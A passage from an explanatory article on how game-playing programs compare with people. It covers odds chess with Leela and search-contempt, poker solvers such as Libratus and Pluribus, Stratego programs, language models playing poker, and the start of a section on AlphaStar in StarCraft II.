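Some engines have a setting called contempt, which makes them treat the opponent as weaker than themselves. Komodo's team planned to use it against Smerdon, but it evidently wasn't enough. Contempt worked better in Leela Chess Zero, whose network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. According to Sadler, playing the best moves matters much less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension. To have any chance of winning, the engine often has to accept an even worse position, such as by sacrificing a couple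 of pawns.

Leela's developers put versions with contempt on the free chess site Lichess, where anyone could challenge them. The first results at larger odds were modest. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the program's strength in rapid games at about 1800 without its queen and 2250 when the opponent also lacked a knight (queen-for-knight odds). Lichess ratings run well above FIDE's. Leela played worse as it gave up more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that when Leela started without its bishops, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

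### Training against human mistakes

The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. A Leela network played without a piece against a network trained on games between people to imitate human play. The two never exchanged colours, so the odds network learned strong play for one side and human play for the other. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. That is about a hundredth of what AlphaZero needed, because the developers started from a strong existing network.

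The effect at knight odds was large. In an unofficial online match in 2024, grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman played 18 games against the machine at the same time limit as Smerdon. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports 14 wins for the machine, 2 draws and 2 losses. The machine thus scored five-sixths of the points, whereas Komodo had scored one-sixth against Smerdon in 2020. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, this is a gain of about 560 Elo points with the same handicap. The players, the hardware and the informal setting may explain part of the difference, but it is too big for them to explain all of it. Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters, about a third of the points.

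The networks improved Leela's judgement, but at odds, searching more positions still made it stronger only up to a point, after which it became weaker. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, puts the best number at about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, Leela began to play like a normal engine.

Monte Carlo tree search at first follows the network's guesses about which replies are likely, and these resemble human choices. As visits accumulate, the search shifts towards the replies that turn out best for the opponent. It eventually finds the refutation of every trap and rates each one as useless, although a person with a few seconds to think might well fall for it.

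Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops this shift on the opponent's side only. At positions where the engine is to move, the search works as usual. At positions where the opponent is to move, it works as usual until the position has received N visits. The distribution of visits among the replies is then frozen, and for every later visit the search picks reply a at random with probability

P(a) = n(a) / N

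where n(a) is the number of visits that the reply had received when the limit was reached. The engine can therefore look as deeply as its time allows while the opponent it imagines gets no better at finding replies. If N is infinite, the method is the same as ordinary search.

Suppose that a quiet move leaves the engine with a value of −0.6. A trap leads to equality, 0, after the natural replies but to −0.9 after one that is hard to find. Ordinary search eventually sends nearly all its visits to the hard reply, so it values the trap at almost −0.9 and plays the quiet move. If the distribution freezes at 10 visits and the hard reply has received one of them, the trap is worth

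0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09

and the engine plays it. This is the right decision as long as the opponent finds the hard reply less than two-thirds of the time.

Joshi compared both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

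Ordinary search won fewer games with 20,000 positions than with 800, while search-contempt kept improving. If these percentages are treated as scores, search-contempt's advantage at 800 positions is about 160 Elo points. The Lichess programs gained a similar amount against people, about 150 points according to Joshi, after the developers added the method in February 2025. The larger advantage at 20,000 positions was against a program, which cannot detect after a few losses that it is facing traps.

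The method has not completely solved the problem. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, said in the same discussion as Kaufman that the developers now divide the search in two. One part examines the opponent's replies normally to prevent blunders, and the other continues to sample from the frozen distribution. Even so, if the engine searches long enough, it finds the replies that refute its tricks and stops trying them.

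An odds engine plays something close to a best response to typical human play, while ordinary Stockfish plays an approximate equilibrium strategy. The opponent may adapt to a best response, but this risk matters little when the engine's position is lost, because safe play would also lose. The risk matters more once the person has given back enough material that the game is no longer theoretically lost, and the developers have recently made the search examine more positions in that case.

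Besides using trickery, the odds engines avoid even exchanges, which is the reverse of titotal's method and makes sense against any opponent. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He believes that the odds engines also do better than normal engines against other programs, though the gain is smaller against traditional programs than against those that imitate people.

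### Results against strong players

Newer versions of Leela have beaten some of the best players in the world at handicaps that looked decisive a few years ago. In the table, 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move, and the last column shows the machine's share of the points.

| Machine starts without | Opponent | Time for the person | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, 9 games | 3+2 | 94% |
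| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 16 games | 3+2 | 88% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 18 games | 15+10 | 83% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 8 games | Classical | 44% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 14 games | 3+2 | 68% |
| Rook | Players in the world top 50, 59 games | Mostly 3+2 | 75% |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, 31 games | 90+30 | 71% |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 in bullet, 446 games | 1+0 | 81% |

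Nakamura, one of the best fast players ever, played LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds. He won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, ten of them in a row. He had meant to play only three games, but he continued after losing the second and third. Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, points out that this result was much better than other leading players had managed. Members of the world top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

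Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost by 4½ to 9½, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. His result was about 210 Elo points better than in his knight-odds match, but some of that improvement came from having White. The developers estimate that White is worth about 100 points in odds chess, more than in normal chess. Kaufman also used faster hardware for the second match, which would have worked against Nakamura. In one-minute (bullet) games, Nakamura drew a match with Leela at queen odds.

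Leela can still beat very strong players in fast games when it starts without its queen. Kaufman and Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, report that it won 338 one-minute games at these odds, drew 50 and lost 58 against Lichess players rated over 3000. Kaufman added that the best players needed an extra second per move, or an extra minute at the start, to score more than half.

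Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge from March 2026, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a match of 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. With three minutes and no extra time per move, the machine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed one extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games under the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize, by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best result was 25 to 32, by Felix Xie, an international master. Two other international masters, Vincent Rothuis and Kacper Drozdowski, scored around 30 per cent or above, and everyone else scored well below that.

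Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the machine. Leela often blocked the position, making it hard to progress without giving material back. Kramnik had used closed positions against Deep Fritz in 2002, and now the machine used them to defend. Leela also drew often because it accepts a repetition of moves when far behind. A draw is a good result for the side without a queen, but draws did not help anyone win the prize.

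Amateurs can use the same willingness to repeat moves. Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian enthusiast with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three draws against Leela at rook odds. He locked the pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares, in one game until move 125. This anti-computer tactic stopped Leela from getting through, but Restrepo made no attempt to use his extra rook. Winning is much harder. ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master (a title below FIDE master), needed almost 100 attempts to beat Leela with Black at rook odds.

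### Slow games

Blitz results overstate what the machine can do at a given handicap, because people make far more mistakes when they are short of time. The largest test at slow speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prizes for wins and draws encouraged serious play. They played at a chess club, which made it hard to consult an engine. Against most of them, Leela started without a rook. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one graphics card in Kaufman's home.

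Leela won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and these results gave it a performance rating of about 2321. Against the nine titled players, all rated about 2150 or higher, its performance rating was 2417. The report attributes the difference to early draws by repetition, which weaker players accepted and stronger ones declined. Leela also won both games it started without a knight, one of them against the top-rated player, an international master rated 2463. When it started without two knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one, and a computer crash caused one of the draws.

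The five human winners all simplified the position into a won endgame, as titotal had done. The losers mostly avoided crude blunders, but Leela kept the positions complicated until they overlooked something, and one serious error was often enough to make the game close. Lichess calculates a player's accuracy from how much each move reduces their winning chances, as evaluated by an engine. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent, while some losers reached 90 to 92 per cent. This shows how little room for error an extra rook leaves, but the winners' scores are high partly because of how accuracy is defined, since someone who starts with a won game and wins it will usually have reduced their chances very little.

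The report estimates that in classical chess a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against a top engine that starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. If the engine's normal rating is about 3500, removing a knight offsets roughly 900 Elo points at this level, and removing a rook roughly 1,100. A 2600 player would score about 0.6 per cent against such an engine without a handicap, compared with 50 per cent at knight odds.

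These estimates could easily be wrong by 100 points or more. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23 and were probably stronger than their official ratings. The figure for knight odds is based on only a few slow games. Material also does not convert into Elo at a constant rate. Before the Jerusalem event, the developers had valued a point of material at about 70 Elo, a rook at 4.6 points and a knight at 3. By those values, the two handicaps would differ by only about 110 Elo, compared with 200 in the later estimate.

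Benjamin's match against Leela in January 2025 is the best evidence on knight odds at classical speed. He won 4½ to 3½, winning the first two games, drawing five and losing one. After the third game Kaufman raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions, and Leela then won one game and drew four. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could be coincidence. The developers introduced search-contempt a month after the match, so a grandmaster of Benjamin's strength might find the present version harder.

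### What thinking time is worth

The Jerusalem report compares its results with fast games at the same handicap. In blitz against players in the world top 50, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses at rook odds, a performance rating of 2909. In classical games its performance rating was 2321. The machine moved quickly in both cases, so the report attributes the difference of nearly 600 points to people playing better when they have time to think. The usual estimate of this difference in games without odds is about 500 points.

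In a game of 40 moves, the blitz players had about 6.5 seconds per move and the classical players about 165 seconds, or 25 times as long. Spread evenly over that range, the 600-point difference is roughly 130 Elo per doubling of thinking time. The true figure may be lower because the two groups were very different. The blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, and the machine tends to perform better against stronger opponents. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the difference to about 490 points, or 105 per doubling.

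Either figure is large. In the simpler four-in-a-row game described earlier, people gained nothing from extra time. In chess there is much more to check, and a player who starts with an extra piece can use the time to look for a tactic that would lose that piece. Even one extra second a move matters in very fast games. Three minutes for 70 moves is about 2.6 seconds a move, so the second a move that Kaufman added to the queen-for-knight challenge increased the player's time by almost 40 per cent.

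The programmer Christopher Whittington doubted that such fast games prove anything, because players can too easily overlook something obvious. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that few titled players would play long games for a small prize, and that cheating is harder to detect when people have more time. Kaufman agreed that the machine's performance would fall by several hundred points in slow games. He also said that people given full queen odds usually have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. At smaller odds, many losses come from a series of small errors, which is closer to being outplayed.

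Most of the evidence therefore comes from conditions that favour the machine. The programs had played over a million online games on Lichess by December 2025, but many were casual, and players chose their own opponent and time limit. The enthusiasts who build the programs also publish most of the analysis. Kaufman runs the main programs at home on two consumer graphics cards and tests new versions mostly against programs that imitate people.

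Thinking time also limits the machine. In the forum discussion after the Benjamin match, Jouni Uski complained that Leela was giving time odds of about 100 to 1 as well as a knight. Before search-contempt, extra time would not have helped much, since a longer search could make the program play worse at odds. With search-contempt, it may help considerably, as it did in Joshi's test. The break-even ratings of 2400 and 2600 thus apply to a machine that thinks for a second or two while its opponent thinks for minutes.

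## Poker and Stratego: games with hidden information

Unlike chess players, who see the whole position, poker players see only their own cards and must judge the opponent's from bets that may be bluffs. Programs have beaten the best people at two-player poker since 2017 and at the board game Stratego since 2025. Bluffing and reading an opponent had long looked like human strengths, because they seem to depend more on psychology than on calculation. The programs use hardly any psychology, because they can calculate how much to bluff.

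### Why minimax fails

Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the last round of a simplified poker hand with 100 chips in the pot. Anna's hand is equally likely to be better or worse than Ben's, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet 100. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or he can call by adding 100.

Anna should always bet with the better hand. If she bluffs by betting with the worse hand, she wins 100 if Ben folds and loses 100 if he calls, and his choice depends on how often he thinks she bluffs. Minimax passes fixed values up the tree, so it can't handle the bluff, which has no fixed value. A program could instead solve each deal as if both hands were face up, but it would then conclude that Anna should never bluff, because Ben would always call if he could see that her hand was worse.

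The table shows Anna's average winnings per hand.

| Anna bluffs with | Ben always folds to a bet | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None of her weak hands | 50 | 100 |
| Half of them | 75 | 75 |
| All of them | 100 | 50 |

If Anna bluffs with half her weak hands, she averages 75 whatever Ben does. Always bluffing or never bluffing with them can earn more, but either one drops to 50 once Ben works out what she is doing. Ben can hold her to 75 by calling half the time, so these two strategies form an equilibrium, which both players can follow without reading each other's faces.

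Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the strongest early poker programs. They explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that the value of an action in games with hidden information depends on how likely the player is to take it. The right decision also depends on situations that never arose. When Anna bets with a strong hand, whether Ben should call depends on what she would have done with a weak one. A program therefore can't solve one branch of the game tree in isolation.

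### Regret matching

Full-sized poker has far too many decisions to balance one by one like this. Programs instead approximate an equilibrium by playing against themselves and adjusting. The basic rule is regret matching. The regret for an option is what the player would have earned by choosing it in every round so far, minus what the player earned. In the next round, the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative values. If no option has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability.

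Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors for a player whose regrets start at zero. The regrets and probabilities are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Regret added | Total regret | Probabilities for next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

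In the first round the player chose rock against paper and lost a point. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The player therefore favours scissors in the next round and loses to rock. After three losses, the totals of these differences are equal for all three options, but only because the opponent happened to play each option once.

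The probabilities usually keep swinging, but their average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. After three rounds this average is still far from the equilibrium, at about 17 per cent rock, 39 per cent paper and 44 per cent scissors. As both players keep following the rule, their regret per round shrinks towards zero. Once neither player could have gained more than ε a round by sticking to a single option, each player's average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

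Counterfactual regret minimization extends the rule to games with many decisions in a row. It keeps separate regret totals for every decision point, meaning each combination of cards and bets a player could see. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision point if the player were trying to reach it. In the version Brown and Sandholm used, one player tries every action in each simulated hand, while the other picks actions at random according to its current probabilities. The program then compares each action's result with the average and adds the difference to that action's regret.

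In 2015, researchers used this approach to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. That game has about 10¹³ decision points, while no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes cutting this to about 10¹² by treating similar situations as identical. For example, a $501 bet counts as $500, and the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round become 1.25 million groups. The paper calls the solution to this smaller game the blueprint.

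### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus's blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but crude for the last two. When a hand reached the third round, Libratus built a much finer model of the rest of that hand (a subgame) and solved it during play.

To do this, it had to assume something about which cards the opponent might hold. The simplest assumption is that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, but an opponent who has done something else can exploit that. Brown and Sandholm's safer method gives an imaginary opponent a choice at the start of the subgame. For each possible hand, the opponent can play on against the new strategy or take what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. Solving the game with this choice included produces a strategy that leaves the opponent little or no reason to play on, whatever the hand.

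Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on smaller versions of poker for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

| Exploitability in | Blueprint alone | Assuming that the opponent follows the blueprint | Safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91 | 6 | 23 |
| Large two-round game | 41 | 397 | 10 |
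| Three-round game | 346 | 79 | 73 |

Subgame solving that assumes the opponent follows the blueprint gave the best result in one of the three games, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as no subgame solving. The safe method helped in all three games.

Libratus also solved a new subgame whenever the opponent bet an amount that its model did not include, whereas earlier programs rounded the bet to the nearest size in their models. In a small test game, solving a new subgame instead of rounding cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119. Against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, the blueprint alone roughly broke even (a loss of 8 ± 15), while the full system won by 63 ± 28.

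### Matches against professionals

In April and May 2015, Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, played four of the world's best two-player no-limit hold'em specialists at a Pittsburgh casino. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *LIFE is NOT Chess*, the researchers thought that people learning from each other and from the same books might have settled on a style that a self-taught program could beat. After 80,000 hands, the professionals were ahead by $732,713 in play money. Their individual results ranged from a win of $529,033 for Bjorn Li to a loss of $80,482 for Jason Les, according to The Robot Report.

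With a big blind of $100, the professionals won about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is a wide margin in poker, where *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's typical win rate at about 50 thousandths. But poker involves so much luck that even over 80,000 hands the lead fell short of statistical significance, as *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) reports.

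Libratus's result in January 2017 was much clearer. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it beat Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, and it finished ahead of each of them. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.0002. They were not fully independent, since both sides changed their play during the match, but this is unlikely to explain the margin. The players also had a reason to try hard, because $120,000 of the $200,000 prize pool depended on how well each of them did.

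The professionals' best chance was to find bets that Libratus handled badly. In the first two betting rounds, it usually still rounded unfamiliar bets to a size in its blueprint. In the Anna and Ben example, if Anna bets 150 instead of 100, Ben should call 40 per cent of the time, but a program that treats the bet as 100 will call 50 per cent of the time. Anna can then earn 87.5 a hand instead of 80 by betting 150 with her strong hands and never bluffing.

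Libratus used the professionals' own bets to find these gaps. At the end of each day, it checked which sizes they had bet most often in the first betting round and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It picked a few of these sizes and calculated equilibrium replies to them overnight on a supercomputer. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the new replies to its strategy. In most cases this did not involve predicting what the professionals would do. The new replies were sound against any opponent, so they closed a gap to all the professionals even if only one had found it.

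Kasparov had faced a similar problem in 1997, when Deep Blue's engineers could change the program between games. Libratus's repairs were part of the program itself and used about 3 million of the project's roughly 25 million processor-core hours. The professionals were trying to exploit specific flaws, and the machine had enough computing power to remove some of them before the players could profit much. Libratus played no comparison match without the overnight repairs, so nobody knows how much they contributed to the margin.

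Brown and Sandholm then moved on to six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything. Even if nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, two players who change together may take money from a third. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) nevertheless reports that their program Pluribus was stronger than top professionals. Pluribus used similar methods and did not adapt to its opponents.

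The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and an evenly matched player would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that the program won these games by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

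### Poker since 2019

Matches like these have become rare because, as Provost and colleagues point out, good players are expensive to hire and the matches take weeks. The annual competition between poker programs also ended in 2018. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of that last competition, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. Its maker sells it to poker players as a training tool. Serious players now spend months memorising which opening hands such programs raise, call or fold, so today's professionals would probably do better against Libratus than those of 2017 did.

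Researchers have since extended the methods to games with far more hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to. Stratego was one of the hardest cases.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. A poker opponent can hold 1,326 pairs of cards, whereas there are more than 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces in Stratego. Libratus's method considers every hand the opponent might hold, and a program can't do the same for that many arrangements.

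DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and used almost no search during games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) reports that it reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, expected it to do very well at the World Championship too.

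He was too optimistic. In demonstration games at the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain why its earlier record of 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon was misleading. Most strong players had left the site by then, and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. Sokota and colleagues were building a rival system and had an interest in discounting DeepNash's record, but the championship results support their explanation.

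Their own program, Ataraxos, does search during play. It has one network that arranges the pieces, one that chooses moves and estimates who will win, and one that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play is unstable in such games because each new strategy is trained to beat the last one, so training can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers reduced this instability by penalising strategies that strayed too far from random play. As training went on, they gradually relaxed the penalty and made smaller changes to the strategy.

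Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It tries each possible move against them, continues each game for up to 40 turns and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its probabilities towards the better moves and uses them to pick a move at random. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

Sokota and colleagues measured how much the parts of this search matter.

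| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the hidden pieces moved at random | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| Search free to depart from the network's own choices | 1733 |

The last version is much weaker than the program with no search at all. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. If unconstrained, it picks moves that work only against that imagined opponent, a mistake similar to assuming that a poker opponent follows the blueprint. The second row shows the effect of inferring what a piece is from how it has moved, which is the closest thing in Stratego to reading an opponent. This inference was worth about 70 points, with wide margins of error.

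In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at number one in the rankings. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a result at least this good would happen about once in 3,900 series. The conditions were good for Niemeijer. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, he was paid extra for wins and draws, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At that year's World Championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

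Margins were smaller in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side and more luck.

| Opponent in Barrage | Version of Ataraxos | Wins, losses and draws for Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | No search | 29, 17, 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | No search | 36, 12, 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | No search | 26, 21, 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Full search | 31, 14, 5 |

Niemeijer did worse in his second series even though he had already had 50 games to study how the program arranges its pieces.

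The players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved, although bluffing was supposed to be a human strength. They said it avoided some common bluffs but tried others that people consider much too risky, and that it seemed to be lucky all the time. It learned this style from 163 million games of self-play, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 45,000 years.

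Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, so money was not the main obstacle. Another university team had similar success with Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained their program for a week on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so they still won about a quarter and just over a third of their games, respectively.

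### Language models at poker

All these programs were built for a single game or trained separately for each one. General-purpose language models can explain poker theory fluently but play much less well. Provost and colleagues had a range of models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, without any tools. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) then gave three models a library of rules written by expert players. An ordinary program identifies the situation, looks up the relevant advice and rules out unreasonable actions, and the language model chooses from the remaining actions. The table shows losses to GTO Wizard AI in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

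| Player | Loss when playing alone | Loss with expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 | |
| A program that always folds | 646 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Slumbot | 194 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |

GPT-4, from 2023, lost about twice as much as a program that folds every hand. By 2026 the best models were losing less than Slumbot, the best publicly available program a few years earlier. They still make some very basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by getting wrong whether they were of the same suit. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen without even a pair. The expert rules cut losses by 49 to 61 per cent, partly by keeping track of such details for the model.

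The professionals of 2017 lost a similar amount to Libratus, 147 per hand. The similar losses do not show that language models play as well as those professionals, because the opponents were different and GTO Wizard AI does not adapt. Provost and colleagues found that the models vary their play too little. GPT-5.3, for instance, re-raised before the flop (the first shared cards) only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold in response. Someone who looked for such habits would probably win much more from these models than GTO Wizard AI does.

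Newer models do better in small games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran over 40,000 matches between twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, in 50 computer-generated betting games. In 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, the leading models did as well as an equilibrium strategy would. These games are tiny compared with hold'em. The models gained about 0.7 chips a game when the researchers told them the opponent's strategy, but their own reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve their results.

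### What equilibrium play gives up

Libratus did almost nothing to identify its opponents' habits, which limited how much it could win by exploiting them. Anna gains by giving up bluffs only if Ben keeps calling more than half the time. A beginner probably will, but a capable adversary might call a few times to persuade her to stop bluffing.

An equilibrium strategy only breaks even at rock-paper-scissors, but it wins money at poker. Provost and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. A player who chooses rock too often makes a frequency mistake, which loses nothing until an opponent exploits it. A poker player who calls with a hopeless hand loses money even to an opponent who ignores the player's habits. Poker is complicated enough that even professionals make mistakes of the second kind, and Libratus's winnings came mainly from these.

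Brown and Sandholm faced the same trade-off when they designed Libratus. Removing actions that the blueprint rarely took turned its narrow loss to Baby Tartanian8 into a narrow win, but made the strategy more predictable. They left this step out of the later betting rounds against the professionals, who would have had 20 days to notice the predictable play.

No program plays an exact equilibrium in full-sized no-limit hold'em or Stratego, so a patient opponent might find a weakness to exploit. A professional who is good at spotting habits could win money from amateurs faster than Libratus would, but that skill would win nothing against an exact equilibrium strategy.

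## StarCraft II and Dota 2: real-time games

Chess and poker players take turns, so physical speed usually helps them little. In a real-time game both sides act continuously, so a program may win by clicking faster or more accurately than a person, without having a better plan. A program first beat a top professional at StarCraft II in December 2018, and another beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and make plans that may take many minutes to produce results.

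In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build an army and send out scouts to see what the other is doing. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro".

Good micro can decide a battle between equal armies. Suppose three units fight three identical ones, each with 100 points of health and each doing 10 points of damage a second. Each side fires at one enemy at a time. If neither side does anything else, they destroy each other. But if one side pulls each damaged unit out of range just in time and loses no shots, it keeps all three firing. It kills an enemy every 3.3 seconds and takes 100 + 67 + 33 = 200 points of damage, so all three units can survive. Doing this in several places at once takes speed and accuracy more than strategy.

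### AlphaStar's first matches

DeepMind's program AlphaStar played its first matches against professionals in private. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. He had to play Protoss, one of the game's three races, although he specialised in another. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, by the same score.

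DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes these wins to better decisions rather than speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. These averages are weak evidence, though. TLO's figure was high partly because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Such bursts matter most in battles. AlphaStar also received data on all visible units across the map at once, while the professionals had to move a camera to see them.

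Synced (2019) describes a game in which MaNa and AlphaStar had almost equal resources. AlphaStar's attack looked bizarre to many viewers, but its superhuman control of individual units turned the battle in its favour. An attack that works only with such control may be the right choice for the program, but it doesn't show that the program understands the position better than its opponent.

### MaNa's win

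DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and that day MaNa played another game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as people do. MaNa won by repeatedly flying a transport called a warp prism to AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to meet this small threat, and the transport left again. AlphaStar never adopted a defence that occupied less of its army, such as leaving a few suitable units at home. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army and then attacked.

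AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls AlphaStar's response to MaNa's raid a blatant failure to manage units sensibly. MaNa noticed the flaw during the game and kept exploiting it, a good example of flexible reasoning. His success also depended on that specific weakness, since an opponent that defended sensibly would have lost little to the raid.

It is unclear how much the camera contributed to the loss. The camera version had trained for only seven days, and DeepMind rated it almost as strong as the version without a camera. The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* also doubts that the restricted view caused the loss. In the earlier matches, DeepMind had drawn a different agent from its pool for each game, so neither professional could exploit a weakness he had found in the previous game.

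### League training

DeepMind had already tried to remove such weaknesses by training many agents against each other. As in Stratego, an agent trained by ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. Playing against all past versions reduces this problem, but many of the games are then against opponents that the agent already beats easily. This method also exposes only the weaknesses that the past versions happen to attack.

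Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the full version of the solution, a league with three kinds of agent:

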